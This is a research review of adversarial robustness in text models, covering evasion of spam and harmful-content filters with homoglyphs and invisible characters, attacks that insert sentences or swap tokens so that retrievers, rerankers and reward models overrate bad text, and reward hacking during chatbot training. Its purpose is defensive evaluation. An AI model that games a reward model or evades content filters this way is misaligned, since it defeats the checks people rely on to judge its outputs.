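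The gap is the relevant measure for a company checking whether its filter is safe, since 20% of the homoglyph spam still gets through. To judge whether robustness transfers between families, the gain is more useful, as is the share of the possible gain in the last column. That share is higher for homoglyphs than for spacing, although spacing belongs to the same family as the training noise. The other four same-family attacks have higher shares, but each is calculated from a possible gain of less than four points.

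Differences of a few points are also within the variation between training runs. The filter trained on two attacks caught 98.7% of the spam with invisible characters, while the filter trained on all nine caught 94.6%, although both had trained on that attack. Each version was trained once. The paper describes a test set of 300 altered messages, but its ensemble scores, given to two decimal places, fit a set of 392, in which one point is about four messages.

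The 99.5% for full training may be slightly inflated, because the researchers say in one passage that the altered training messages came from the test set and in another that they came from the training set. For the two-attack version, they state clearly that none of the altered training messages came from the messages used to test it.

A better test of transfer within the family would use a visible attack that badly damages the untrained filter, such as altering several letters in every keyword. Without one, the study can't separate the effects of an attack's severity and its distance from the training attacks. BERT caught 96.4% of messages in which digits or symbols replaced similar-looking letters, but 41.3% of those in which foreign letters did. The foreign letters may be harder for BERT to process, or more letters may have been replaced in those messages.

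### What the filter may have learned

It is surprising that training on inserted letters and invisible characters helped BERT handle homoglyphs. BERT may have learned to rely on more of the message, so that one damaged keyword mattered less. Or it may have learned to treat strange tokens as a sign of spam. This shortcut could reduce the training loss because the researchers altered only spam, so every damaged training message was spam. It would transfer to homoglyphs, which also produce strange tokens, and it would not hurt the test results, because every damaged test message was spam as well.

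For homoglyphs, the shortcut of treating altered text as spam is partly justified, since few people put a Cyrillic letter inside an English word by accident. But people often make typos in messages to friends, and some invisible characters are common in legitimate text, such as emoji that combine several symbols and ordinary Persian spelling. Testing the filter on legitimate messages with the same alterations would show whether it had learned this shortcut.

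Invisible characters may have contributed little to the result. In *SpamDam* (2024), an earlier study of SMS spam, they had no effect on a multilingual BERT filter, no matter how many the attacker inserted, probably because BERT's standard tokeniser deletes such characters before it splits the text. They lowered the detection rate of Salman and colleagues' version of BERT only slightly, from 99.0% to 94.9%. Training one filter on inserted letters alone and another on invisible characters alone would show which produced the gain on homoglyphs.

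The earlier study also shows that testing on spam alone can be misleading. Its most effective attack inserted control characters that delete their neighbours on the screen, which got 20.0% of spam messages past the filter. Adversarial training reduced the figure to 4.8%, although the training included the same attack. But the filter had learned from data with very few legitimate messages, and on a balanced test set it flagged 70.8% of the legitimate ones, which makes it useless even though it is hard to evade. Adding ordinary tweets as examples of legitimate text reduced the false-positive rate to 0.74%, but the tests of adversarial training used the filter trained without them.

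### An earlier test with ten kinds of noise

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested the same question more broadly. They trained RoBERTa on every noise type except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each type. The ten types were both kinds of letter scrambling, keyboard slips, human misspellings, dropped vowels, missing last letters, joined words, inserted symbols, respellings by sound and look-alike characters. They applied each type at three strengths, aiming to alter 20%, 50% or 80% of the words. Unlike the spam study, this one altered texts with every label, so the presence of noise did not indicate the correct label.

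The table gives the average improvement under noise, in percentage points of the model's original score on clean text. The tasks are labelling parts of speech, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and recognising toxic comments.

| Training noise | Parts of speech | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same type as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All types except the one in the test | 4 | 10 | 9 |
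| One other type | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Mixed-noise training achieved between a quarter and three quarters of the improvement from training on the right type. It also did better than training on one wrong type. This is some of the most direct evidence that variety in training helps with noise left out of training. The toxic-comment figures overstate the benefit of noise training, because it also raised the score on clean comments from 0.93 to about 0.96 (guessing gives 0.5). That accounts for roughly three points in each row of the last column.

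A developer who happened to choose the right single noise type for training could match or beat the mixture. On sentence pairs with most words altered, the mixture scored 68.5% on middle scrambles and 66.6% on dropped vowels, while a model trained only on full scrambles scored 78.1% and 69.5%. The mixture mainly protects against choosing a poor single type. It also lowered accuracy on joined words from 69.1% to 62.8%, probably because of the full scrambles, since training on those alone lowered it to 50.9%.

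Look-alike characters (homoglyphs) were among the held-out types that gained most. At the highest noise level, the toxic-comment score on text containing them rose from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.75 without any look-alikes in training. Training on look-alikes gave 0.85. In part-of-speech labelling, the mixture closed 63% of the gap at the lowest noise level and 59% at the middle one, but only 29% at the highest. The 66% Salman and colleagues found for homoglyphs is therefore not unusual.

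Eger and Benz also drew the boundaries between families differently from the spam study, grouping noise types by how well training on one helped with another. The first group contained look-alike characters (homoglyphs), keyboard slips, human misspellings, dropped vowels and inserted symbols. The second contained the scrambles, and the third contained respelling by sound. Eger and Benz noted that performance on homoglyphs improved with almost any training noise. If families are defined this way, homoglyphs and inserted letters belong together, and the 38-point gain in the spam study was within a single family.

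RoBERTa improved more on held-out noise than Belinkov and Bisk's translation models did, probably because it was pretrained, it was trained on more types of noise, and its inputs contained more undamaged words.

### One vote, half the votes, or all of them

Noise training left a fifth of the homoglyph spam undetected, so Salman and colleagues tried ensembles. They compared the minority rule, which labels a message as spam if at least one model votes for "spam", with the majority and consensus rules.

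The members differ in how they break text into units, rather than specialising by noise type. BERT uses a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, fastText uses overlapping letter sequences, and an LSTM (a recurrent network) uses whole words, replacing unfamiliar ones with a single "unknown" token. The researchers chose them because earlier work had found that an attack on one text model often fails on another with a different tokeniser. The table gives detection rates, with single BERT models at the top for comparison.

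| Filter | Rule | Unaltered spam | Spacing | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no noise training | – | 99.0 | 94.1 | 41.3 |
| BERT, two attacks | – | 99.7 | 96.4 | 79.7 |
| BERT, all nine attacks | – | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT | Minority | 99.7 | 96.7 | 83.4 |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT | Majority | 99.2 | 80.1 | 45.4 |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT | Consensus | 90.8 | 43.4 | 18.4 |
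| Seven models | Minority | 99.7 | 96.9 | 85.0 |
| Seven models | Majority | 89.0 | 32.9 | 17.6 |
| Seven models | Consensus | 51.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT trained on two attacks | Minority | 99.7 | 97.2 | 88.6 |

Under the minority rule, three models trained without noise caught slightly more homoglyph spam than BERT did after training on two attacks. The LSTM accounts for most of this, since it caught 72.4% by itself. If the three models missed messages independently, the vote would miss 0.276 × 0.587 × 0.666 = 11% of the spam and catch 89%. It caught 83.4%, so the models tend to miss the same messages, but not always.

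Replacing BERT with the version trained on two attacks raised the homoglyph figure to 88.6%. The paper's table and an earlier passage both give this figure, although one sentence gives 91.42%. The combination beats the noise-trained BERT alone by 8.9 points on homoglyphs and 2.5 on reordering. On the other attacks it adds at most 1.2 points, because the noise-trained BERT's scores were already close to the maximum.

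The majority and consensus rules did badly, and got worse as the ensemble grew. Four of the seven models caught less than 45% of the visibly altered messages, and three of those caught less than 20%. Under the majority rule, weak models lower detection by outvoting a good one, which they cannot do under the minority rule.

None of the ensembles matched BERT trained on all nine attacks, which caught 99.5% of the homoglyph spam. Adding a known attack to the training data works better than voting, and voting is useful mainly against attacks that nobody has thought of.

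The tests probably underestimate what a determined spammer could do, because Salman and colleagues, like Nguyen and Le, seem to have reused the same altered texts for every defence. One of the downloaded models caught more spam with inserted letters (89.0%) than without (78.3%), which would be strange if the attack had been aimed at that model.

### The cost in legitimate messages

The detection rates above count only spam, and under the minority rule, adding a model to the ensemble can never lower them. Three useless filters that each flag a random 20% of all messages would together flag 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the spam, but also 49% of the legitimate messages. A high detection rate under this rule therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags.

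Salman and colleagues report false-positive rates for the minority rule on unaltered messages. They also point out that most real traffic is legitimate, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. If spam makes up a share π of all messages, D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

precision = D·π / (D·π + F·(1 − π))

They calculated this only for BERT trained on all nine attacks. The next table extends the calculation to the ensembles, for 10,000 unaltered messages, 1,000 of them spam.

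| Filter | False-positive rate | Spam missed | Legitimate messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no noise training | 0.30% | 11 | 27 | 97% |
| BERT, all nine attacks | 0.82% | 13 | 74 | 93% |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT, minority | 2.86% | 4 | 257 | 79% |
| The same with BERT trained on two attacks | 2.94% | 5 | 265 | 79% |
| Seven models, minority | 11.36% | 2 | 1,022 | 49% |

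Replacing the fully trained BERT with the best ensemble would catch eight more spam messages but block 191 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much spam uses disguises left out of training. Going from three models to seven is hard to justify in any setting, because it blocks another 765 legitimate messages while catching only two more unaltered spam messages and raising homoglyph detection by less than two points.

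Some of the published false-positive rates can't be right as they stand. Under the minority rule, an ensemble's rate can't be lower than any member's rate on the same messages, or higher than the sum of its members' rates. The seven models' rates add up to 6.4%, but the reported rate for their ensemble is 11.36%. The rate for the three-model vote is 2.86%, slightly lower than the LSTM's own 2.90%. The researchers may have retrained some models or used a different test set for the votes.

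The false-positive rate depends more on which models are in the ensemble than on its size, which they treat as the cause. Among the downloaded models, going from three to five raised the rate from 0.82% to 13.80%. Almost all of the increase comes from one model, which flags 13.02% of legitimate messages by itself. Another model flags only 0.52% and catches 70.9% of the homoglyph spam. Adding only that model to the original three would have raised homoglyph detection from 45.2% to at least 70.9%, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.34%.

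A fair comparison would also adjust the single models' thresholds. A filter like BERT gives each message a probability of being spam, and lowering the threshold for flagging catches more spam but causes more false alarms. If the threshold for BERT trained on two attacks were lowered until it flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, as the ensemble does, it would probably catch more than 79.7% of the homoglyph spam. The study doesn't include this test, so part of the ensemble's nine-point lead may come from a tendency to flag more messages, whether spam or legitimate.

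### Choosing a rule for real traffic

Based on these results, Salman and colleagues recommend the majority or consensus rule, or the minority rule with only three models, for bank alerts and one-time passwords, where a blocked message can lock someone out of an account. For channels full of advertising, they recommend the minority rule with five or seven models.

The paper gives no false-positive rates for majority or consensus voting, so no measurement supports the recommendation for banks. However, the individual models' rates set upper limits. When fastText, the LSTM and BERT vote, consensus can't flag more legitimate messages than BERT alone, so its false-positive rate is at most 0.30%. A majority can flag a legitimate message only if fastText or BERT does, so its rate is at most 0.34% + 0.30% = 0.64%.

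These rates are low, but even a bank, for which false alarms matter most, would do better with a single model than with the majority vote. BERT without noise training has a false-positive rate of 0.30% and catches 94.1% of the spam with added spaces, while the majority vote catches 80.1%. The two are about equally poor on homoglyphs. BERT trained on all nine attacks flags 0.82% of legitimate messages and catches nearly all the altered spam.

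### A weighted ensemble for harmful posts

Averaging the members' scores avoids the minority rule's built-in bias towards flagging. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combined a weighted average with adversarial training in a detector for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. It works in three steps:

1. The language model LLaMA rewrites the post N times, keeping its meaning.
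2. Five detectors, all related to BERT, each estimate the probability that the original and every rewritten version are harmful.
3. A small network gives each of the 5(N + 1) estimates a weight, and the system compares their weighted average with a threshold.

The initial weights are based on the assumption that disagreement is a sign of unreliability. A version of the post gets less weight if the detectors disagree about it, and a detector gets less weight if its estimates vary a lot between versions. Training on altered posts then refines the weights, alternating between the weighting network and the detectors and using separate data for each.

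Chai and colleagues trained the system on three attacks, which edit characters, replace words with synonyms and rephrase sentences. ExplainDrive, the attack left out of training, finds the words that most influence a detector and alters them in several of these ways. The table gives accuracy on altered tweets from a collection of rumours.

| Version of the system | Known attacks | Held-out attack |
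|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| Fixed weights for the five detectors | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| No adversarial training | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa as the only detector | 78.9 | 69.2 |

Using five detectors instead of RoBERTa alone added 6.7 points on the known attacks and 13.7 on the held-out one. BERT alone scored 65.1% on the held-out attack, lower than RoBERTa alone. Adversarial training added 3.9 points on the known attacks and 3.6 on the held-out one, so nearly all of its benefit carried over. The elaborate weighting added only about one point. Unlike the spam scores, these figures include harmless posts, so the system couldn't improve them simply by flagging more posts.

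This result looks better than the one the spam filters achieved on homoglyphs, but the held-out attack, ExplainDrive, was also closer to the training attacks. It combines kinds of edit that the system had already seen, so the test contains nothing resembling a new noise family. Chai and colleagues didn't train a version on ExplainDrive for comparison. The 2.7-point drop from known to held-out attacks may not be a failure to generalise, because ExplainDrive was the hardest of the four attacks for an undefended BERT, fooling it 75% of the time.

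In a separate test with BERT as the only detector, adversarial training lowered ExplainDrive's success rate from 75% to 63%, while rewriting the posts lowered it to 32%. Adding the other four detectors to the rewriting lowered it to 20%. Rewriting has an advantage over noise training because it does not depend on having seen the attack before. However, it takes a lot of computation, because every post needs a call to a language model and 5(N + 1) detector runs, where N is the number of rewrites. Ten rewrites therefore require 55 runs.

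Chai and colleagues also derive a guarantee for rewriting with one detector. If its estimates have variance σ² and their mean lies a distance δ on the correct side of the threshold, then

probability of a correct answer ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)·δ²)

With σ = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and ten rewrites, the guarantee is 80%. But the formula assumes that the detector's errors on different versions are uncorrelated, and versions of the same post share a topic, a tone and often key words. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, the variance of their average would be more than half of σ² instead of one eleventh, and with these numbers there would be no guarantee. More rewrites would hardly help, because they reduce only the part of the error that the versions don't share.

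## Search rankers and reward models trained against several attacks

Homoglyphs often got past a spam filter trained on other edits, although the message looks the same to a reader. Adding a sentence to a text differs even more from swapping letters. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes experiments on whether training against small edits protects against added sentences, and vice versa. It also describes models trained against both at once.

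### Scores instead of classes

A text scoring model takes a text and outputs a number. Search engines use two kinds, retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns the query and every passage in a collection into vectors, and scores each passage by how close its vector is to the query's. A reranker processes the query and one passage together, which is slower, so it usually only reorders the best results from a first search. A third kind, the reward model, scores answers to a user's prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots by reinforcement learning.

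An attack on a scoring model succeeds when a bad text outscores a good one. The first group of attacks makes small changes to a bad text, such as an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer. A program searches for changes, step by step, until the passage ranks first or the answer outscores the preferred one. The researchers used three sources of changes:

- random edits, which corrupt, move or repeat characters and words
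- gradient-guided swaps, which use the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens, much as Ebrahimi and colleagues did against translators
- language-model swaps, which take replacements from a model that fills blanks with words that fit the context

In one example, a passage about trees ranked first for a query about caffeine after 40 gradient-guided swaps.

The second group of attacks inserts content. The attacker adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a good text and succeeds if the new version outscores the original. Against search models, the attacker can also put the query into an irrelevant passage. In the earlier *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) put a random sentence at the start of relevant passages, and GPT-4o still gave 53% of them the top relevance grade.

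Some successful language-model swaps bring a bad text closer to what a good text would contain, so the scoring model has not clearly made an error. In the published examples, the passage about trees ends up warning of coffee poisoning, and a harmful answer ends by calling the content it describes illegal, though both texts are still bad.

### Five training methods

The researchers trained a retriever based on BERT, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. They compared five methods:

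- **Random edits.** The model trains on texts with random changes to their characters and words. This needs no gradients.
- **Gradient swaps.** The model's gradients identify damaging token replacements, and the model trains on the resulting texts. The edits therefore target its own weaknesses.
- **Embedding perturbation.** PGD, the stepwise attack from the image experiments, changes the token vectors inside the model. The new vectors need not match any real token, so the attack can take the small steps that text itself doesn't allow.
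- **Inserted content.** The model trains on texts with added sentences or queries, so that it stops rewarding them.
- **Paraphrases.** The model trains on texts that a language model has reworded without changing their meaning.

Each method has a weak, a medium and a strong setting. For embedding perturbation, the setting is ε, the limit on the change. For the others, it is the weight of the added loss. The researchers chose the settings separately for each method, so "medium" doesn't mean the same amount of training across methods.

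### Does stronger training help against other attacks?

For each query or prompt, the researchers computed the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, counting no adversarial training as zero strength. They measured robustness to edits mainly by how many edits the attack needed, and robustness to insertions by how often the insertions succeeded. The table reverses the sign for insertions so that a positive number always means stronger training helped.

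| Model | Attack | Random edits | Gradient swaps | Embedding perturbation | Inserted content | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Random edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever | Gradient swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever | Language-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever | Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
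| Retriever | Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker | Random edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker | Gradient swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker | Language-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker | Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker | Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
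| Reward model | Random edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model | Gradient swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model | Language-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model | Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on random edits or gradient swaps helped against all three kinds of edit, including language-model swaps, which none of the models were trained on. Training on edits helped much less reliably against insertions, and vice versa.

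A correlation measures how regularly robustness rises with strength, not by how much. The retriever's correlation for embedding perturbation against inserted sentences is 0.58, but the strongest setting lowered the attack's success rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%. Training on inserted content lowered it to 4.5%. The reward model's correlation for training on inserted content is only 0.42, although that training stopped nearly all the successful insertions. Very few insertions had succeeded before, so most prompts probably left nothing to improve.

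The next table gives the percentage success rates of attacks at medium strength, so lower is better. The last column shows ordinary performance, which is ranking quality on a scale of 0 to 100 for the reranker and accuracy in picking the preferred answer for the reward model.

| Model | Training | Random edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
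| Reranker | No adversarial training | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Random edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| Reranker | Gradient swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 | 61.5 |
| Reranker | Embedding perturbation | 91.1 | 97.6 | 94.9 | 20.1 | 62.2 |
| Reranker | Inserted content | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.20 | 61.9 |
| Reranker | Paraphrases | 95.9 | 98.3 | 94.5 | 21.1 | 62.3 |
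| Reranker | All except paraphrases | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.32 | 62.4 |
| Reward model | No adversarial training | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| Reward model | Random edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| Reward model | Gradient swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| Reward model | Embedding perturbation | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 | 63.3 |
| Reward model | Inserted content | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
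| Reward model | Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 | 62.7 |
| Reward model | All except paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Training the reranker on random edits made inserted sentences slightly more successful, and training it on inserted content made edits slightly more successful. This may be because the two groups of attacks call for different responses. A model must not raise a bad text's score because of small local edits, but it must lower a good text's score when the local change is an inserted advertisement. A model that has learned to overlook local damage could overlook the advertisement too.

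The reward model was the exception. Training on inserted content lowered the success rate of random edits from 93.3% to 85.0% and raised the average number of steps per attack from 98 to 163. The drop in success is probably not specific to inserted content, because the weakest embedding perturbation lowered the rate to 84.3% and the weakest paraphrase training to 86.3%. However, inserted content was the only method for which the average number of steps rose with every increase in strength.

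The high success rates are partly due to the size of the search, which ran for up to 512 steps. With the full search, attacks succeeded against the untrained retriever 99.7% of the time, and 78.0% of the time after strong training on random edits. With a smaller search of 128 steps, these rates were 72.2% and 9.3%. The training therefore mostly slowed attacks rather than preventing them, and a test with only the smaller search would have greatly overstated the protection.

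Even among attacks that insert text, robustness to one kind may not carry over to another. Tamber and Lin trained two detectors that differed only in the sentences inserted into relevant passages during training. One was trained with varied sentences drawn at random from the web, and the other with hateful sentences. On seven test collections, the detector trained on hateful sentences missed 12% to 26% of random insertions, while the one trained on random sentences missed at most 9% of them. The detector trained on random sentences also caught nearly all the hateful insertions, except in a collection of COVID-19 research, where it missed 12.7%.

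### Training on edits and insertions together

The researchers trained the combined models on random edits, gradient swaps, embedding perturbation and inserted content, each at medium strength. They left out paraphrases because these had helped very little.

Mixing the training methods did little harm to robustness against the attacks that the models had trained on. The combined reward model was as robust as each specialist on that specialist's own attack, or slightly more so. The combined reranker scored five or six percentage points below the specialists on random edits and gradient swaps, but almost matched them on inserted sentences. Each method kept the same weight as when used alone, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had split their training sentences between kinds of noise. That split may explain part of their mixed model's deficit, since the drops here were smaller, but the tasks are too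 different to be sure.

The combined training helped much less against language-model swaps, which were held out of training. These swaps still succeeded 92.4% of the time against the reranker, 97.0% against the reward model and 100% against the retriever. Attacks did take longer, with the average rising from 88 steps to 116 for the reranker and from 49 to 83 for the reward model.

Strong training on one kind of edit did better on this test than the medium-strength mixture. Training on random edits alone lowered the reranker's failure rate to 88.7%, and training on gradient swaps alone lowered the reward model's to 89.7%. Stronger training against one attack therefore helped more than adding other attacks, at least for resisting other edits. The mixture's main advantage is that it also covers insertions.

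More ordinary training data may also help. Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs of answers, had no adversarial training as far as the researchers know. Its 3-billion-parameter version starts from the same language model as the researchers' own. Language-model swaps needed an average of 180 steps against this version, more than twice as many as against the combined model. But random edits succeeded against it 57% of the time, and against the smaller and larger versions 84% to 86% of the time, so neither more data nor a larger model is a dependable defence.

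Adversarial training did little harm to ordinary performance. Across all five methods, three strengths and three models, the largest fall in the average score was 0.7 points, and many scores rose. The combined training raised the retriever's score from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Strong embedding perturbation lowered the retriever's score on one collection of questions from 51.6 to 42.5, even though it raised the retriever's average slightly.

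The researchers did not build an ensemble of the specialists, so the experiment can't show whether combining separate models would work better than mixed training.

### Why paraphrases helped in another study

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found much wider benefits from paraphrase training. They trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores, by minimising

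(R(y) − s)² + α · (R(y) − R(y′))²

Here R is the model's score, s is the human score and α, usually 10, sets the strength of the second term. They tested the model on 28 kinds of change, including typos, homoglyphs and added quotation marks. On ordinary conversations, changes other than paraphrasing lowered a standard model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the new model's by 8.3.

Part of this improvement comes from the new model starting lower, with 90.5% accuracy on unaltered conversations compared with 93.6% for the standard model. Accuracy on altered text is a better measure. It rose by three to four points in three of the four categories but fell from 75.3% to 73.1% in safety.

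The transfer is still real, and the type of test probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The 28 changes are the same for every model, whereas a search can keep probing each model for weaknesses that remain after training. The second term in the loss may also have helped, because the model was less robust when Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues only added the paraphrases to the training data.

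### Chatbots trained with a hardened reward model

Reinforcement learning is itself a search against the reward model, because the chatbot tries different answers and learns to produce those that score well. These may include bad answers that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

To test whether robustness helps here, the researchers trained chatbots with 8 billion parameters, using either an ordinary reward model or a combined one. Another language model compared their answers. The chatbots trained with a combined reward model won about 46% of comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, they won 52% to 54%. This advantage is small but statistically significant. These chatbots also drifted less from their original behaviour, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

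The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary answers than the one without adversarial training (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain some of the gain. The high-strength version was barely more accurate (67.1%) but produced similarly good chatbots, so robustness probably contributed. No chatbot was trained with a specialist reward model, so it is unclear whether the mixture was necessary.

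Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had earlier trained a language model to be the attacker. For a prompt x and an answer y, it earned

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

when the target reward model's score R₁ was above the average for ordinary answers, and a much lower reward otherwise. R₂ is a second reward model's score, and λ was between 8 and 12. The attacker therefore looked for answers that the target liked and the second model strongly disliked. Against three leading reward models, human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks as successful, compared with at most 20% for TextFooler.

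Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks, and chatbots trained with the reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Training was also more stable than with ensembles that averaged several reward models' scores or penalised their disagreement, although those models did not specialise by attack. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the chatbots worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect this was because the attacks were too alike.

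## Large models that resist typos without noise training

Most of the defences so far add noise or attacks to training on purpose. Large language models are exposed to some noise by accident, because the web text they are trained on contains plenty of misspellings. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this exposure protects them only partly. Current models still lose accuracy when one word in ten contains a typo, and the loss depends heavily on which words are misspelled. Training on several kinds of noise or combining specialised models may therefore still be useful.

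### Typos in current language models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words of each question, using either keyboard slips or letter swaps. The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage, practical common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

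| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026, lost about as much accuracy as GPT-4o from 2024, though its successors may do better. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering seemed to make it more vulnerable, but the evidence is thin because each GPT average comes from only 400 questions and has a standard error of about two points. The effect also varied by task. With reasoning on, keyboard slips did much more harm when the model had to choose a continuation, but less harm on common-sense questions.

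Much of the damage from swaps comes from altered numbers. Swaps lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 97% to 82% in mathematics, but by an average of only 1.7 points on the other three tasks. Among mathematics problems that the open-weight models had solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Part of the loss is a fault of the test, because swapping the digits of "48" gives "84", which changes the problem and its correct answer.

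In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to mathematics problems. Swaps in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. A model can usually work out a damaged word from its context, but it can't recover a quantity that appears only once in this way.

At the heaviest noise level, with 30% of the words altered by keyboard slips, Mistral-7B got 45% of the common-sense questions right, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Damaged option labels or badly formatted answers may therefore explain some of the loss.

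Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with numbers in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* by never altering digits or number words. Their program follows the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages, swaps only letters typed with different hands, and alters longer words more often. On average, English readers judged 10.0 of 15 sentences from the program natural, compared with 4.8 when it ignored the keyboard layout.

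In tests of 18 open-weight models on tasks including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension, typos in 10% of the words lowered the average scores of the instruction-tuned models by 4% to 10%. Larger models lost less in two of the three families. In Gemma 3, for example, the loss shrank from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. In Qwen3, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%. Neither instruction tuning nor more worked examples in the prompt made models reliably more robust. Losses also varied greatly by language. The Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian and nothing in English.

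Realistic typos did less harm than edits that ignore keyboard layout. With 70% of the words altered, a Gemma model solved 38.8% of mathematics problems with realistic typos, 12.0% with layout-blind edits and 16.4% with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining data already contains realistic typos. If so, real misspellings should also do little harm, but in translation they did slightly more harm than layout-blind edits at every noise level. This may be because the Wikipedia collection includes some edits that change the meaning. The large gap in mathematics could simply arise because the realistic method leaves numbers unchanged, if the other two methods do not.

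### Translators compared as noise increases

Peters and Martins provide a control case for noise training, because none of the open translation models they tested had any training designed to make it robust. They measured quality with COMET, a trained model that scores a translation against the original sentence and a human translation. Scores for good systems are in the high 80s. They altered between 10% and 100% of the words in each test text, then fitted a straight line to the change in score:

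COMET(p) − COMET(0) ≈ s · p

Here p is the share of altered words and s is the slope, which estimates how many points the score would change if every word were altered. A slope of −20 therefore means a loss of about two points when a tenth of the words contain typos, if the line fits well at that level. Heavy noise dominates the estimate. The least-squares slope is

s = Σ p · [COMET(p) − COMET(0)] / Σ p²

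and if p rises in steps of 10%, the four levels from 70% upwards have about three quarters of the weight. The slope is therefore a better guide to badly damaged text than to the occasional typo.

The results for English to German are as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Clean COMET | Swapped letters | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, trained for one language pair | 74 million | 84.6 | −73.6 | −69.4 | −56.4 | −74.1 |
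| NLLB, 202 languages | 3.3 billion | 87.8 | −22.5 | −22.1 | −3.7 | −26.2 |
| Tower, a language model tuned for translation | 7 billion | 88.2 | −19.4 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Unknown | 88.5 | −3.9 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −8.2 |

On clean text, the four models score within four points of each other. With letters swapped in every word, OPUS loses 74 points and GPT-3.5 loses four. Belinkov and Bisk's 2017 translation models could not handle such text without noise training.

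Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference. NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the 3.3-billion version when translating English to French. M2M, another multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, was only slightly more robust than OPUS. Even an NLLB model with 600 million parameters did better than M2M.

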